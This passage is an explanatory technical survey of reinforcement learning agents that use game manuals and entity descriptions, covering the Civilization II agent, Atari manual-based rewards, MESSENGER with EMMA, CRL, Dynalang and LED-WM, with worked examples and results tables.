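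As an example with made-up numbers, suppose only the five features in the table matter, all weights start at 0, and α is 0.1 (the experiments used 0.0001). In the first roll-out, the settlers irrigate, and R is 1.2. The agent had predicted 0, so each of the five weights in the left column rises by 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12. The prediction for irrigating is now 0.6. The prediction for building a city is 0.12, because the two actions share the last feature. In the second roll-out, the agent builds a city, and R is 0.9. Each weight in the right column rises by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.12) = 0.078. The predictions are now about 0.68 for irrigating and 0.51 for building. If the agent keeps trying both actions with these results, the predictions approach 1.2 and 0.9.

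In this situation the words add nothing, since "action is irrigate, terrain is plains" would separate the two actions just as well. They become useful when the agent considers something it hasn't tried, such as building a city beside a river. An agent with the manual can select the sentence about rivers, which contains both "build" and "river". If it has already learned from other situations to associate "build" with building cities and "river" with river squares, it can add the two weights to get a useful estimate. This is roughly how Branavan and colleagues explain why text should help.

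The same rule trains the choice of sentence. In the network, each sentence has its own weights uᵢ, which multiply an input x describing the state, the action and the manual. With the sign put right, the update for the chosen sentence is

uᵢ ← uᵢ + α (R − Q) Q̂ x (1 − p(yᵢ | x))

where Q̂ is the value the agent predicts when it uses this sentence, multiplied by the sentence's probability. As long as Q̂ is positive, a sentence becomes more likely for similar decisions if the roll-out ended better than predicted, and less likely if it ended worse. The update for the word labels has the same form. At the start of each turn, all weights are 0, so every sentence has the same chance of selection, 1 in 2,083. Q̂ is also 0, so the first update changes only w. The agent can't learn which sentences are useful until it has begun to connect their words with results.

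As with the Windows agent, every decision in a roll-out gets the same credit, whether it was good or bad. A roll-out contains about 360 decisions (18 units for 20 steps), so the 500 roll-outs per turn provide about 180,000 decisions over which to average out the resulting noise.

### How much the manual helped

Branavan and colleagues tested the agent in two-player games against Freeciv's built-in opponent, set to "Normal" difficulty, the middle of five levels. The map had 1,000 squares, the smallest size the game allows. A full game could last several days, so in the main test they counted only wins within the first 100 steps. This standard was demanding, since neither side ever won in that time when the built-in opponent played itself.

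| Player | Games won within 100 steps | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Full model with the manual | 53.7% | 3.5 |
| Manual, but no word labels | 46.7% | 3.5 |
| Full model with scrambled text | 40.3% | 3.4 |
| No text, network with hidden layers | 26.1% | 3.1 |
| No text, simple linear Q | 17.3% | 2.7 |

Each figure comes from 200 games that all began from the same initial position, so the standard errors reflect chance during play but not how the results might differ on another map.

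The scrambled text is the most informative control. Branavan and colleagues shuffled all the words of the manual at random, which kept each word's frequency but made the sentences meaningless. The network's size and design stayed the same. If the full model had won only because it was a bigger network with more features, it should have done equally well with the scrambled text.

The player given jumbled text did worse than the one given the real manual, but much better than the players without text. Jumbled text raised the win rate 14 points, from the best text-free player's 26.1% to 40.3%, and putting the words in their proper order added another 13. So only about half of the advantage over the best text-free player came from what the sentences meant, and closer to a third of the advantage over the simple linear player. The rest probably came from the larger network, which had more ways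 to fit the results of the roll-outs. A little may have come from the vocabulary, since a jumbled sentence containing "irrigate" still matches the label of an action.

The 13-point difference is also uncertain, since the standard errors of the two win rates imply a 95% range of roughly 4 to 23 points. The agent did benefit from reading, and another experiment supports this. When the researchers gave it random portions of the manual, its win rate rose roughly in line with the amount of text.

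The evidence for the word labels is weaker. They added 7 points, a gain that Branavan and colleagues described as not statistically significant in the first version of the paper, published in 2011. With random labels the agent won 44% of games, about the same as with none. Oddly, the agent won 39.6% of games without any information from the parser, but only 33.0% when it lost just the feature for the word that each word depends on. The 33.0% is lower than the result with scrambled text, even though this agent had the real manual. The benefit of the manual evidently depended a good deal on the choice of features.

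The agent had little help in connecting words to the game. Of the 256 labels in the game, 135 also occur in the manual, but they make up only 3.2% of its text. When Branavan and colleagues removed the features that detect these matches, the agent still won 49.0% of games. It could use the score to learn most of the connections, such as the one between grassland and the words "city" and "build".

The agent with the manual still won far more often than a simpler player without one when both had the same computing time per step, even though the simpler player could run more roll-outs in that time.

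### The corrected figures

MIT News reported in 2011 that the manual had raised the agent's win rate in full games from 46% to 79%. These figures, which come from the 2011 version of the paper, are wrong. *Non-Linear Monte-Carlo Search in Civilization II* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2011) also reported wins in over 78% of games. Freeciv had a bug that sometimes crashed it in the middle of a game. The researchers first thought the crashes were random, but later discovered that they happened more often in games the agent was losing. They fixed the bug and reran the games for the 2012 article.

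| Player | Full games won, 2011 (50 games) | Full games won, corrected (100 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model with the manual | 78.8% | 65.4% |
| No text, network with hidden layers | 62.2% | 31.5% |
| No text, simple linear Q | 45.7% | 24.8% |

The correction lowered every win rate but widened the lead of the player with the manual over the best text-free player from about 17 points to 34. That makes sense, because leaving losing games out of the count most helps a player that loses often. There are no full-game results with scrambled text, so we can't tell how much of the 34 points came from reading. The figures for the first 100 steps are the same in both versions.

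### Which sentences the agent chose

Someone would have to mark the relevant sentences for every position in every game to judge the agent's choices directly, so Branavan and colleagues used an easier test. They mixed the manual with an equal number of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and measured how often the agent chose a sentence from the manual. Guessing would give 50%. The agent did so 71.8% of the time over the first 100 steps and 94.2% over the first 25, which means it averaged only about 64% over the remaining 75.

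The researchers attribute the fall to the manual, which is meant for first-time players and concentrates on the opening. Few of its sentences are useful later in the game, so the agent gains little in score by preferring them to financial news. Two other results fit this explanation. After about 25 steps, the network's weights shifted from the text towards the game itself. An agent that had the manual for only the first 50 steps won 53.3% of games, practically the same as an agent that had it throughout.

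Even the 94.2% score shows only that the agent could tell manual sentences from newspaper sentences, some of which also contained words like "city". An agent that always chose the wrong sentence from the manual would score 100%. The word labels allow a stricter check, because a person can annotate the manual without knowing the game position. Over the first 100 steps, 45.1% of the agent's labels were correct, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The agent was much better at telling action words from state words (78.9%), so most of its errors involved background words.

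All the players, with or without text, learned the same basic strategy of developing simple technologies, building an army and attacking the opponent's cities as early as possible. The manual helped the agent do this better but didn't lead it to slower strategies. This was partly because the agent was looking for the fastest way to win, and partly because many of the slower strategies need units to work together.

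When the researchers presented the work in 2011, some audience members objected that a more sophisticated learning system could have beaten the text-free players used for comparison. Eugene Charniak, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought this was beside the point. He told MIT News that what mattered was that the system "was able to extract useful information from the manual". The scrambled-text control answers the objection better than the win rates without text, because it keeps the learning system the same and changes only the sentences. It doesn't settle what a single manual, the same in every game, can add in principle.

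### Rules from text

*Reading to Learn* (Eisenstein, Clarke and colleagues, 2009) had already used game documents, but to recover a game's rules, such as which moves are valid, rather than a strategy for winning. Branavan and colleagues describe the method as having two separate stages. First, a statistical model extracts logical formulas from a collection of documents without any labelled examples. Then an inductive logic programming system, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples, uses these formulas and recordings of people's games to try to reconstruct the rules.

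The program uses the formulas as features, or building blocks for rules. If a text about a card game often mentions colour and rank together, a formula that relates the colours and ranks of two cards is a good candidate for part of a rule. The program can then use the recordings to determine whether the colours must match or differ. Without the text, it would have to consider every property of every card.

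This division of labour has the advantage of producing explicit rules that a person can inspect. But the program finishes reading before it looks at any games, so the results of play can't correct a misreading. The method also needs recordings that cover the game reasonably well. Branavan and colleagues considered that impractical for anything as large as *Civilization II*, which is one reason their agent learns to read and play at the same time.

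### Rewards from Atari manuals

In *Read and Reap the Rewards*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023) criticize the *Civilization II* agent for relying on features that its designers wrote for that one game. They offer a method that transfers more easily between games. It uses the manual to give the agent extra rewards and does not change the policy network. They tested it on four Atari games, with the manuals published by the original developers.

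One of them, *Skiing*, shows why extra rewards might help. The player steers left or right down a slope, through gates and around trees, and the game gives no useful reward until the end of the run. People learn it in minutes, but Agent57, a system that exceeds human-level performance on all 57 games of the standard Atari collection, needed about 80 billion frames.

The method has two stages. In the first, a language model answers questions by copying passages from the manual. Four questions are the same for every game, such as "What is the objective of the game?" Others ask what happens when the player hits each of ten objects, which the system chooses by how distinctive their names are in the text. The models of the time could not process a manual of two or three pages at once, though a present-day model could.

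In the second stage, a larger language model receives these answers and a further question, such as "Should you hit a ghost if you want to win?", and chooses yes or no. This can require some reasoning. For *Skiing*, the model has to infer that trees are bad for the score from separate statements in the manual that hitting an obstacle loses time and that the aim is to finish quickly.

While the agent plays, a simple program checks whether it has touched an object. Each time it has, the reward becomes

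r′ = r + 5 if the answer for that object was yes, and r′ = r − 5 if it was no

where r is the game's own reward. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can use r′ without modification.

For *Tennis*, *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Breakout*, Wu and colleagues withheld the game's score until the end, to imitate tasks in which success becomes clear only then. They tried four learning algorithms, with these final scores:

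| Algorithm | *Tennis*, without → with manual | *Ms. Pac-Man* | *Breakout* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | −23 → −5 | 452 → 580 | 2 → 14 |
| PPO | −23 → −6 | 204 → 253 | 2 → 9 |
| R2D1 | −23 → −1 | 2,116 → 3,115 | 2 → 10 |
| Agent57 | −23 → 0 | 708 → 1,000 | 2 → 38 |

The improvement in *Tennis* was large and persisted when the researchers repeated the training three times with three of the algorithms. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, A2C's gain was within the variation between runs. In *Breakout*, A2C averaged −4.5 with the manual and 2.1 without it across the repeated runs, although the paper's text describes the manual as consistently better. *Breakout* only awards points, so the negative score is probably a misprint.

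With the normal score, which arrives throughout the game, the manual did not improve the final results. Wu and colleagues do report faster learning, with Agent57 needing up to 112 times fewer steps to match the agent without a manual. In the paper's text this result is for the normal score, but in the table's caption it is for the delayed score. The figure comes from *Breakout*, where the agent without a manual scored only 2 under the delayed score. If the caption is right, the figure is less impressive, because the agent with the manual may just have reached a very low score quickly.

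For these three games, the agent also didn't have to recognise objects. The researchers labelled about 15 frames by hand and used them to read each object's position from the game's memory. The system worked from the pixels only in *Skiing*, with one network to find objects and another to match them to words. In that game it beat both A2C without the manual and MuZero, a more complex algorithm, and improved on random play by 60%. It still fell well short of Agent57, though it used far fewer frames. The vision networks sometimes merged the skier with a tree, so the agent got no penalty for a crash. They also sometimes missed a gate's flag right next to the skier, so the agent got no reward for it.

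Very little of the manual reaches the agent in this design, because each object gets only a yes or a no. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the gameplay sections of Wikipedia articles, which were less than four lines long, and the scores were exactly the same as those in the table above. They present this as evidence that the method works with different sources, but it also follows from how little information the agent receives. In *Breakout*, the ball is almost the only thing the paddle can touch, so a bonus for touching anything would have worked nearly as well as the manual.

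The extra rewards can also distort the goal. Goyal and colleagues designed their language rewards for *Montezuma's Revenge* so that the best policy stayed the same, but a fixed bonus for every contact may change it. An agent playing tennis that gets a reward of 5 each time it touches the ball has some incentive to prolong the rally.

A fixed yes or no also can't express advice that depends on the situation, the kind Branavan and colleagues considered typical of manuals. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, touching a ghost normally costs a life, but after eating an energy pill the player can eat the ghosts for extra points. The official manual therefore advises players to stay close to a pill and tease the ghosts before eating it. The first language model extracted this passage, but the agent couldn't benefit from it because its reward for touching a ghost was −5 for the whole game.

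## Agents that learn the rules of a new game from descriptions

The *Civilization II* agent could use its manual for only one game. Advice to build cities beside rivers does not help in a game without cities, and neither does what the agent learned about the word "river". Barzilay, who helped design that agent, later worked with descriptions instead. In *Grounding Language for Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Narasimhan, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2017) contrast the instruction "Move towards the wooden door", which is useful only where there is such a door, with the description "Red bat that moves horizontally, left to right". An agent that has learned what the description means can apply the same words to a car in another game, whatever the agent's goal there.

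An agent that understood such descriptions of a game's dynamics well could read one for a game it had never played and play sensibly from the first move. The person writing the description wouldn't need to work out a strategy or even know the agent's goal.

### A description for each entity

Narasimhan and colleagues used four games on a 16 × 16 grid. In *Boulderchase* the player looks for an exit while avoiding a scorpion, and in *Bomberman* one of the dangers is a spider. Crowd workers watched recordings of play and described individual entities. Fewer than 3% of their sentences contained instructions for the player. The agent first learned several versions of one game, then continued learning in another game that had its own descriptions.

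The agent represents each entity by two vectors joined end to end, [v_o ; v_z]. It learns v_o for the entity's symbol and computes v_z from the entity's description. For a new entity, v_o is random and carries no information, but v_z can be useful if the agent has already learned some of the words in the description.

The agent uses these vectors to plan, with a method called value iteration. It computes the value of each action and each state again and again, with this pair of equations:

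Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a, Z) [ R(s′, Z) + γV(s′) ]

V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a)

V starts at 0 everywhere. Suppose an exit worth 1 is at the end of a corridor, and γ is 0.8, as in the experiments. After one round, V is 1 in the cell next to the exit. After two rounds, it is 0.8 in the cell before that, and after three rounds, it is 0.64 in the next one. The agent can then walk towards higher values. If a description implies that a scorpion is dangerous, R is negative in the scorpion's cell, and routes through that cell lose value, which gives the agent a reason to avoid them.

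The agent doesn't know T and R, so two small neural networks estimate them, trained from reward together with the rest of the agent. One or three rounds of planning worked best, which limits the planning to short distances. To account for what lies farther away, the researchers added the action values of an ordinary network that doesn't plan.

These are the average rewards over the first 50,000 steps in the new game:

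| First game → new game | No earlier training | Descriptions, no planning | Planning, no descriptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Friends & Enemies* → faster version | −0.24 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| *Friends & Enemies* → *Freeway* | −0.95 | −0.72 | −0.32 | −0.01 |
| *Bomberman* → *Boulderchase* | 2.88 | 3.44 | 3.77 | 5.37 |

The agent with both descriptions and planning did best in every row, although in *Freeway* the planner without descriptions varied so much between runs that the difference could be chance. Descriptions without planning were less reliable. In *Boulderchase*, the agent with only descriptions scored 3.44, slightly less than the 3.77 of an agent that had the same earlier training but neither descriptions nor planning.

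By the end of training, the text had lost most of its benefit. The planning agents reached 12.08 in *Boulderchase* with descriptions and 12.22 without. The rules of the new game never changed, as with the keys in *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the text only saved training time.

How much time a description saves depends on how hard the rules are to discover. *Gym-V* (2026) compares training runs with and without the rules in the prompt in several games. In *Sokoban*, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes and often can't undo a mistake, training without the rules largely failed, while agents given the rules improved steadily. The rules also helped in *FrozenLake* and *2048*. In *Minesweeper*, agents did better without the rules, possibly because the numbers on the board already give plenty of feedback and the text distracts from them.

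Narasimhan and colleagues simplified their agent's task in an important way by attaching each description to its entity. The agent had to learn what "moves horizontally" means, but it never had to work out which thing on the screen the sentence was about.

### MESSENGER

In Read to Fight Monsters, the grid contains the same words as the document, so a goblin on the screen is already labelled "goblin". Hanjie and colleagues designed MESSENGER, the game about carrying a message past an enemy, to remove this help. Their agent sees symbols on a 10 × 10 grid and gets a manual of a few sentences, with nothing to link the two.

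There are twelve kinds of entity, including planes, ships, dogs and mages, and three roles: enemy, message and goal. That gives 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 ways to assign the roles. The agent trained on 44 of them. In the 32 test games, no entity was the message or the goal if it had played that role in training. The agent gets a reward of 0.5 for fetching the message and 1 for delivering it. It gets −1, and the game ends, if it touches an enemy or reaches the goal without the message.

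Crowd workers wrote the manuals by paraphrasing prompts, producing 5,316 different descriptions. The agent must distinguish a "flying machine" from a "winged creature" (the bird). Hanjie and colleagues left the typing errors in, so one description refers to a fleeing "plan" instead of a plane.

An agent can match words with symbols without playing, by tracking which ones occur together. If "airliner" only occurs in manuals for games with a certain symbol on the screen, that symbol is probably the plane. The researchers prevented this for half of the entities. In training, the mage, the orb and the sword always appear together, and so do the dog, the bird and the fish. All three symbols are present whenever the manual mentions the mage, so the agent can't tell which one is the mage by counting. It has to walk into one of them, see what reward it gets and compare that with the manual.

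The game has three stages:

- In stage 1, three entities stand still, two steps from the agent, and it has to go to the right one.
- In stage 2, the entities can chase the agent, flee from it or stay put, and the agent must fetch the message and deliver it.
- In stage 3, there are five entities and six sentences. The message and the goal each have a double, which looks the same but is an enemy and moves differently. The sixth sentence describes something that isn't there.

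A stage 3 manual might therefore mention both a fleeing plane that has the message and a chasing plane that is an enemy. The agent has to watch how the two planes move to tell which is which.

### How EMMA looks up a sentence

Hanjie and colleagues built a model called EMMA (Entity Mapper with Multi-modal Attention) for this game. Attention compares a query with several keys and returns a mixture of the keys' values, giving more weight to values whose keys better match the query. In EMMA, each entity on the screen supplies a query, and each sentence in the manual supplies a key and a value.

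BERT, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, first turns each word i of a sentence into a vector tᵢ. The key k and the value v are two different weighted averages over the words:

k = Σᵢ αᵢ (W_k tᵢ + b_k)

v = Σᵢ βᵢ (W_v tᵢ + b_v)

EMMA learns the matrices W, the offsets b and how to compute the weights α and β from the words. In the trained model, α was high for words that identify the entity, such as "mage", and β was high for words that give its role, such as "enemy".

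Each entity symbol e has its own learned query, q_e. EMMA compares it with the key of every sentence j and computes a description x_e of the entity:

w_j = exp(q_e · k_j / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q_e · kᵢ / √d)

x_e = Σ_j w_j v_j

Here d is the length of the vectors, which is 256 in EMMA.

For a small example with made-up numbers, let d be 4, and take a manual with these three sentences:

1. "The ferry which is approaching you is a deadly adversary."
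2. "The plane fleeing from you has the classified report."
3. "The researcher won't budge and it is a vital goal."

Suppose the four numbers in a value stand for enemy, message, goal and fleeing. (Real vectors are rarely so tidy.) The values of the three sentences are then (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 0). Suppose also that the query for the plane's symbol has a dot product of 8 with the second key and 0 with the others. Dividing by √4 gives 0, 4 and 0, and the weights come to about 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02. So

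x_plane = (0.02, 0.96, 0.02, 0.96)

which represents something that has the message and flees.

EMMA replaces the symbol in the plane's cell with this vector. The remaining layers use the last three of these grids to choose a move. They receive only the plane's description, never its symbol, so one policy for fetching messages can work in every game. If the next manual describes the plane as the enemy, x_plane changes and the agent avoids the plane.

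At the start of training, the queries and keys are random, so every entity gets a blend of the whole manual. Suppose the agent touches the plane by chance and receives a reward of 0.5. The update makes the same move more likely in similar situations, partly by changing the plane's query. In another game the plane is the enemy, so a change that only made the agent approach planes would lose it a point. To help in both games, the change must make the plane's query match sentences about planes.

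Even so, EMMA couldn't learn stage 2 from a random start. Hanjie and colleagues had to train it on each stage in turn, beginning with the easiest.

### What the held-out games showed

| Player | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches words to symbols by counting | 66% | 41% | 3% |
| EMMA | 85% | 85% | 10% |
| Told which sentence describes which entity | 97% | 87% | 80% |
| Human expert | 98% | 98% | 84% |

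Moving at random wins about 8%, 2% and 2% of games in the three stages. EMMA's results on the first two stages are strong evidence that it reads the manual. In stage 1 training, the counting model won 97% of the games whose entities appeared in varied combinations, but only 51% of the games whose entities always appeared together. EMMA won 88% and 87% of these games, respectively.

The third row isolates the problem of matching sentences to entities. Its model uses the same values and later layers as EMMA, but the researchers supplied the correct matches instead of letting it learn them. It scored only 2 points higher than EMMA in stage 2, where the name alone is enough to find the right sentence, but 70 points higher in stage 3. So EMMA's low score in stage 3 comes from failing to use movement to decide which of two sentences goes with which of two identical symbols, not from difficulty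 dodging enemies or understanding that an "adversary" is dangerous.

The human expert saw the first two letters of each entity's name on the grid and didn't have to learn any symbols, so the 98% score in the first two stages was for an easier task than EMMA's. In stage 3, the expert still had to tell the doubles apart by their movement, and did so nearly every time.

EMMA's formula helps explain the failure. The query depends only on the symbol, so two planes have the same query and receive the same x_e. Suppose that, in the example above, the fleeing plane has the message, (0, 1, 0, 1), and the chasing plane is the enemy, (1, 0, 0, 0). With equal weights, both planes get the average, (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5). If the roles are reversed, the fleeing plane is the enemy, (1, 0, 0, 1), and the chasing plane has the message, (0, 1, 0, 0). The average is again (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5), so the agent can't distinguish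 the two games. BERT's vectors reflect the whole sentence, so a real average may preserve some trace of which role went with which movement, but the later layers would have to recover it. Their input also shows very little movement, because the entities move at half the agent's speed and so each makes about one move in three observations.

EMMA mostly failed to learn the task in stage 3, winning only 22% of its training games. In stage 1, by contrast, the model with averaged sentences learned the task but failed to generalise.

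### Sentences added, deleted and reworded

Hanjie and colleagues also changed the manuals of the stage 2 test games. Adding a sentence about an entity that wasn't in the game reduced EMMA's win rate from 85% to 78%. When the manuals used synonyms that had never occurred in training, EMMA won 75% of games, while the counting model's win rate fell to 8.5%. EMMA could rely on BERT, which had already learned from ordinary text that words like "jet" and "airliner" are related.

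Deleting one sentence did far more damage, and EMMA won only 33% of its games. A careful reader could work out the missing role, because there are three entities and three roles. If the manual identifies the enemy and the message, the remaining entity is the goal. EMMA cannot easily make this inference because its weights always add up to 1, so an entity without its own sentence receives a mixture of the sentences about the others. The test was also somewhat unfair, because every manual in training had been complete.

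In another experiment, the agent did get practice in reasoning by elimination. In a quarter of the training games, one sentence in the manual described an entity only by what it was not, such as "the mage is not the message". EMMA then won 59% of the stage 2 test games on average, with a standard deviation of 33 points over three training runs, so it evidently learned to handle these manuals much better in some runs than in others.

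The roles and movements change in the test games, but the agent always has to take a message to a goal and avoid enemies. When the researchers added gold worth 1 point and a trap that took away 1 point, neither of which the manual mentioned, EMMA needed further training to deal with them, though it learned much faster than an agent that started from scratch. But MESSENGER doesn't test whether an agent can understand a description of a kind of rule it has never met.

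### Preventing the agent from memorising roles

With only 44 training games, an agent can also win by memorising roles, as the model with averaged sentences did. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this directly in *Conceptual Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Tasks*.

Their agent, CRL, also replaces each entity with a vector c computed from the text, which they call a concept. In addition, training penalises the mutual information between the concept and the entity's identity e:

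I(e; c) = E[ log( p(e, c) / (p(e) p(c)) ) ]

The first penalty is 0 when the concept c gives no clue about which entity it belongs to, as when c contains only "enemy". The penalty would be high if c contained "enemy, and also a dog", because one could guess the entity from that. A second penalty limits how much information from the text gets into c, to keep out irrelevant wording.

Without first practising on easier stages, CRL won 76% of held-out games in stage 2 and 32% in stage 3. When Peng and colleagues trained EMMA on stage 2 from scratch, it learned the training games, unlike in the original experiments, but won only 45% of the held-out ones. When they removed the two penalties from CRL, its advantage largely disappeared. In stage 3, CRL's 32% was a large improvement on EMMA's 10%, but CRL still won less than half of its training games, so memorised roles can't have been the only problem.

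### Learning to predict the game

EMMA and CRL go straight from text to action, and learn what the words mean only from reward. *Learning to Model the World With Language* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason this is hard. If someone tells a household robot "I put the bowls away", the right response depends on the task. A robot tidying up should go on to the next job, while one serving dinner should fetch the bowls from the cupboard. But whatever the task, the robot can predict from the remark that the bowls are in the cupboard.

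A *world model* learns to make such predictions. For an agent with a manual Z, it estimates

p(sₜ₊₁, rₜ₊₁, endₜ₊₁ | history, aₜ, Z)

which is the probability of the next state, the next reward and whether the game ends, given what has happened so far, the agent's action and the text. The agent can then practise in imagined games, with the world model in place of the environment. Prediction also provides much more feedback than reward. If the manual describes the ferry as chasing the agent and the world model predicts that it will stay put, the very next observation exposes the mistake.

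Lin and colleagues built Dynalang on this principle by extending DreamerV3, an existing world-model algorithm. At each step, Dynalang takes in one image and one word or word fragment. It compresses them into an internal state and learns to predict the next state, from which it can reconstruct the image, the text, the reward and whether the game continues. In MESSENGER, it reads the manual piece by piece before play begins. Its policy learns from imagined sequences of 15 steps, without expert demonstrations. During play, it chooses actions without searching through possible futures.

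This design lets Dynalang treat instructions, descriptions and corrections in the same way. In a simulated home, Lin and colleagues gave agents tasks along with hints, such as where an object was or how to open a particular bin. Dynalang did better with the hints than without them. R2D2, an agent that learned its policy directly from the text, did worse as the language became more varied. Dynalang can also learn from text alone, and pretraining on two million short stories helped it learn stage 2 of MESSENGER.

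Dynalang did better than EMMA on stage 3, but Lin and colleagues measured this on the training games. Nguyen and Lee later trained Dynalang with the published code and tested it on held-out games. It won at most 4% of them in any stage, about the same as an agent that moves at random. Nguyen and Lee suspect it failed because it has no mechanism for linking sentences to entities. A world model with enough capacity can memorise how 44 games work, just as a policy can, so good predictions in training don't prove that it uses the manual.

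### A world model that looks up sentences

*Language-Guided World Models* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) combined prediction with EMMA's attention. Its world model represents a game as a sequence of tokens that give each entity's identity and position, the reward, and whether the game has ended. Before predicting the next tokens, the model looks up the sentence for each entity and adds the result to that entity's identity token. It learned from about 100,000 recorded games, played by simple programs written to win, avoid the enemy, fetch the message, run into the enemy or move at random.

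They preferred a world model to a policy that reads for practical reasons. A robot may have a separate policy for each task. If someone mentions that the floor is slippery, a single change to the world model can affect all of these policies. The robot can also use the world model to show a person what it intends to do before acting.

The tests used a new version of stage 2 called MESSENGER-WM. The easiest setting has new combinations of familiar entities, the medium one gives entities new roles or movements, and the hardest combines the other two. In the hardest setting, 15% of the non-zero rewards predicted by a world model without text were right. A standard Transformer that read the manual reached 50%, and the model with EMMA's attention reached 70%. A model that received perfectly interpreted sentences reached 77%, so most of the EMMA model's remaining errors had little to do with reading.

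Zhang and colleagues used imitation to turn the predictions into a policy. In one method, the agent tried out plans in the world model, and an expert supplied the best action for each imagined situation. In the other, the expert supplied whole plans, and the agent copied those that scored best according to the world model. The researchers trained the expert on the test game itself, so the agent received a good deal of information about the new game that wasn't in the manual. The comparison with the world model without text is still fair, because both had the same expert.

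### LED-WM and the hardest stage

LED-WM, which Nguyen and Lee published in November 2025, doesn't need an expert. Like Dynalang, it uses DreamerV3, but it looks up a sentence for each entity, as EMMA does. Its world model predicts its own next internal state, the reward and whether the game continues. It doesn't reconstruct the screen, because Nguyen and Lee found that reconstruction made the policy generalise worse. The world model learns from the agent's own play, and the policy learns from games that the world model simulates. The agent doesn't plan during play.

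The most important change is in the query. LED-WM computes it from the entity's symbol together with a record of how the entity has moved since the start of the game. For each step, the record contains

D = (p_e − p_a)/‖p_e − p_a‖ · (p_e − p_e′)/‖p_e − p_e′‖

where p_a is the agent's position, p_e is the entity's position and p_e′ is where the entity was one step earlier. The first factor is the direction from the agent to the entity, and the second is the direction in which the entity has just moved. If the agent is at (0, 0) and a plane moves from (4, 0) to (3, 0), the directions are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and D = −1. If the plane moves from (3, 0) to (4, 0), D = 1. Two planes with the same symbol can now have different queries, so the chasing plane can find the sentence about the chasing plane.

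In MESSENGER-WM, where the highest possible score is 1.5, the average scores were:

| Agent | New combinations | New roles or movements | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model without text, expert corrections | 0.75 | −0.41 | −0.21 |
| Zhang and colleagues' world model, expert corrections | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| LED-WM, no expert | 1.31 | 1.15 | 1.16 |

When given plans from a good expert instead of corrections, Zhang and colleagues' model scored 1.18 in the easiest setting, but less than 0.96 and 0.62 in the other two. LED-WM did better than either, without help.

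On the original game, these are the win rates in held-out games:

| Agent | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA, trained on each stage in turn | 85% | 85% | 10% |
| CRL | 88% | 76% | 32% |
| Dynalang | at most 4% | at most 4% | at most 4% |
| LED-WM | 100% | 52% | 35% |

(Nguyen and Lee list EMMA at 88%, 95% and 22%, but those are its win rates in training games.)

LED-WM does surprisingly poorly in stage 2. The training games for this stage always have one entity that chases, one that flees and one that stays put, while the test games can have any combination. On a version of the test that kept the training combination, LED-WM won 97% of games. Nguyen and Lee suggest that CRL copes better because of its protection against misleading patterns in the training data. The new query may also contribute to LED-WM's poor result. In training, each of the three entities moves differently,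 so LED-WM can find the right sentence from movement alone and has less need to learn the names. If all three entities chase the agent in a test game, movement no longer identifies the right sentence. EMMA avoids this problem because it can only match by name.

In stage 3, the doubles differ in how they move, and LED-WM won more than three times as many games as EMMA. It beat CRL by only about 3 percentage points, which is roughly how much results varied between training runs. LED-WM averaged −0.11 points per game. A win is worth 1.5, a loss after fetching the message −0.5, and a loss before that usually −1. With a 35% win rate, that average means most of the losses must have come before the agent had the message, when it had also seen the least movement. Nguyen and Lee tried to improve the policy by letting it practise each test game in the world model first. The average rose to −0.01, but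 results varied too much between runs to show a clear gain.

As of December 2026, the best published win rate on held-out games in stage 3 appears to be 35%, compared with 80% for the model that was told which sentence went with which entity. These agents are fairly small and learned the game's symbols from play, so their scores don't show how well a large language model would do with the same manual and a written record of how everything on the screen had moved.

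## What each kind of agent has to filter out

EMMA and LED-WM both have to find the right sentence for each thing on the screen. An agent that follows an instruction hardly has this problem. In "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf", nearly every word matters, since without "green" or "bottom" the robot might choose the wrong bin or shelf. But the robot can ignore most of what its cameras show, and the instruction helps it decide what to ignore.

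An agent that reads a manual must also filter the text, using only its goal and what it sees to find the few sentences that matter at the moment.

### Using the instruction to filter the image

FiLM uses the instruction to strengthen or weaken whole channels of image features. Some recent robot policies go further and discard parts of the image. A vision-language-action model turns each camera image into a few hundred vectors, called tokens, most of which are irrelevant to the task. In *CogVLA* (2025), a small network scores each image token for its relevance to the instruction, and the model drops the lowest-scoring ones.

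No one labels the tokens as relevant or irrelevant, so *Spatial Representation Distillation and Knowledge Routing for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gets the labels from the action loss L, which measures the error in the predicted movement. Let p_i be the probability of keeping token i. If ∂L/∂p_i is negative, giving that token more weight would improve the prediction, so the router learns to keep it. When the instruction is about a cup, the gradients should be negative for tokens that show the cup but not for tokens that show a poster on the wall.

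This kind of filtering fails if the words have too little influence. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) treats the policy as a product of two factors:

P(a | o, ℓ) ∝ P(a | o) · P(ℓ | a, o)

The first factor is how usual an action is in this scene, and the second is how well it fits the instruction ℓ. If a scene nearly always came with the same task in training, the first factor can outweigh the second, and the robot then carries out the familiar task even when the instruction is empty. Xu and colleagues explain why training permits this with a bound on the information that the instruction adds about the action, which can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If the scene reveals the task, a policy that ignores the instruction does almost as well in training as one that follows it.

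### A game with an instruction and a rulebook

In Read to Fight Monsters, the agent has to filter in both directions. The full game has two monsters and two weapons on a grid. Each monster belongs to a team and has an element, such as fire or poison. Each weapon has a modifier, such as "fanatical" or "arcane", which makes it effective against one element. The agent picks up a weapon by walking onto it, can hold only one at a time, and fights a monster by entering its cell. Its reward is 1 if it defeats the right monster with the right weapon, and −1 if it loses. The monsters move towards the agent 60% of the time and at random otherwise.

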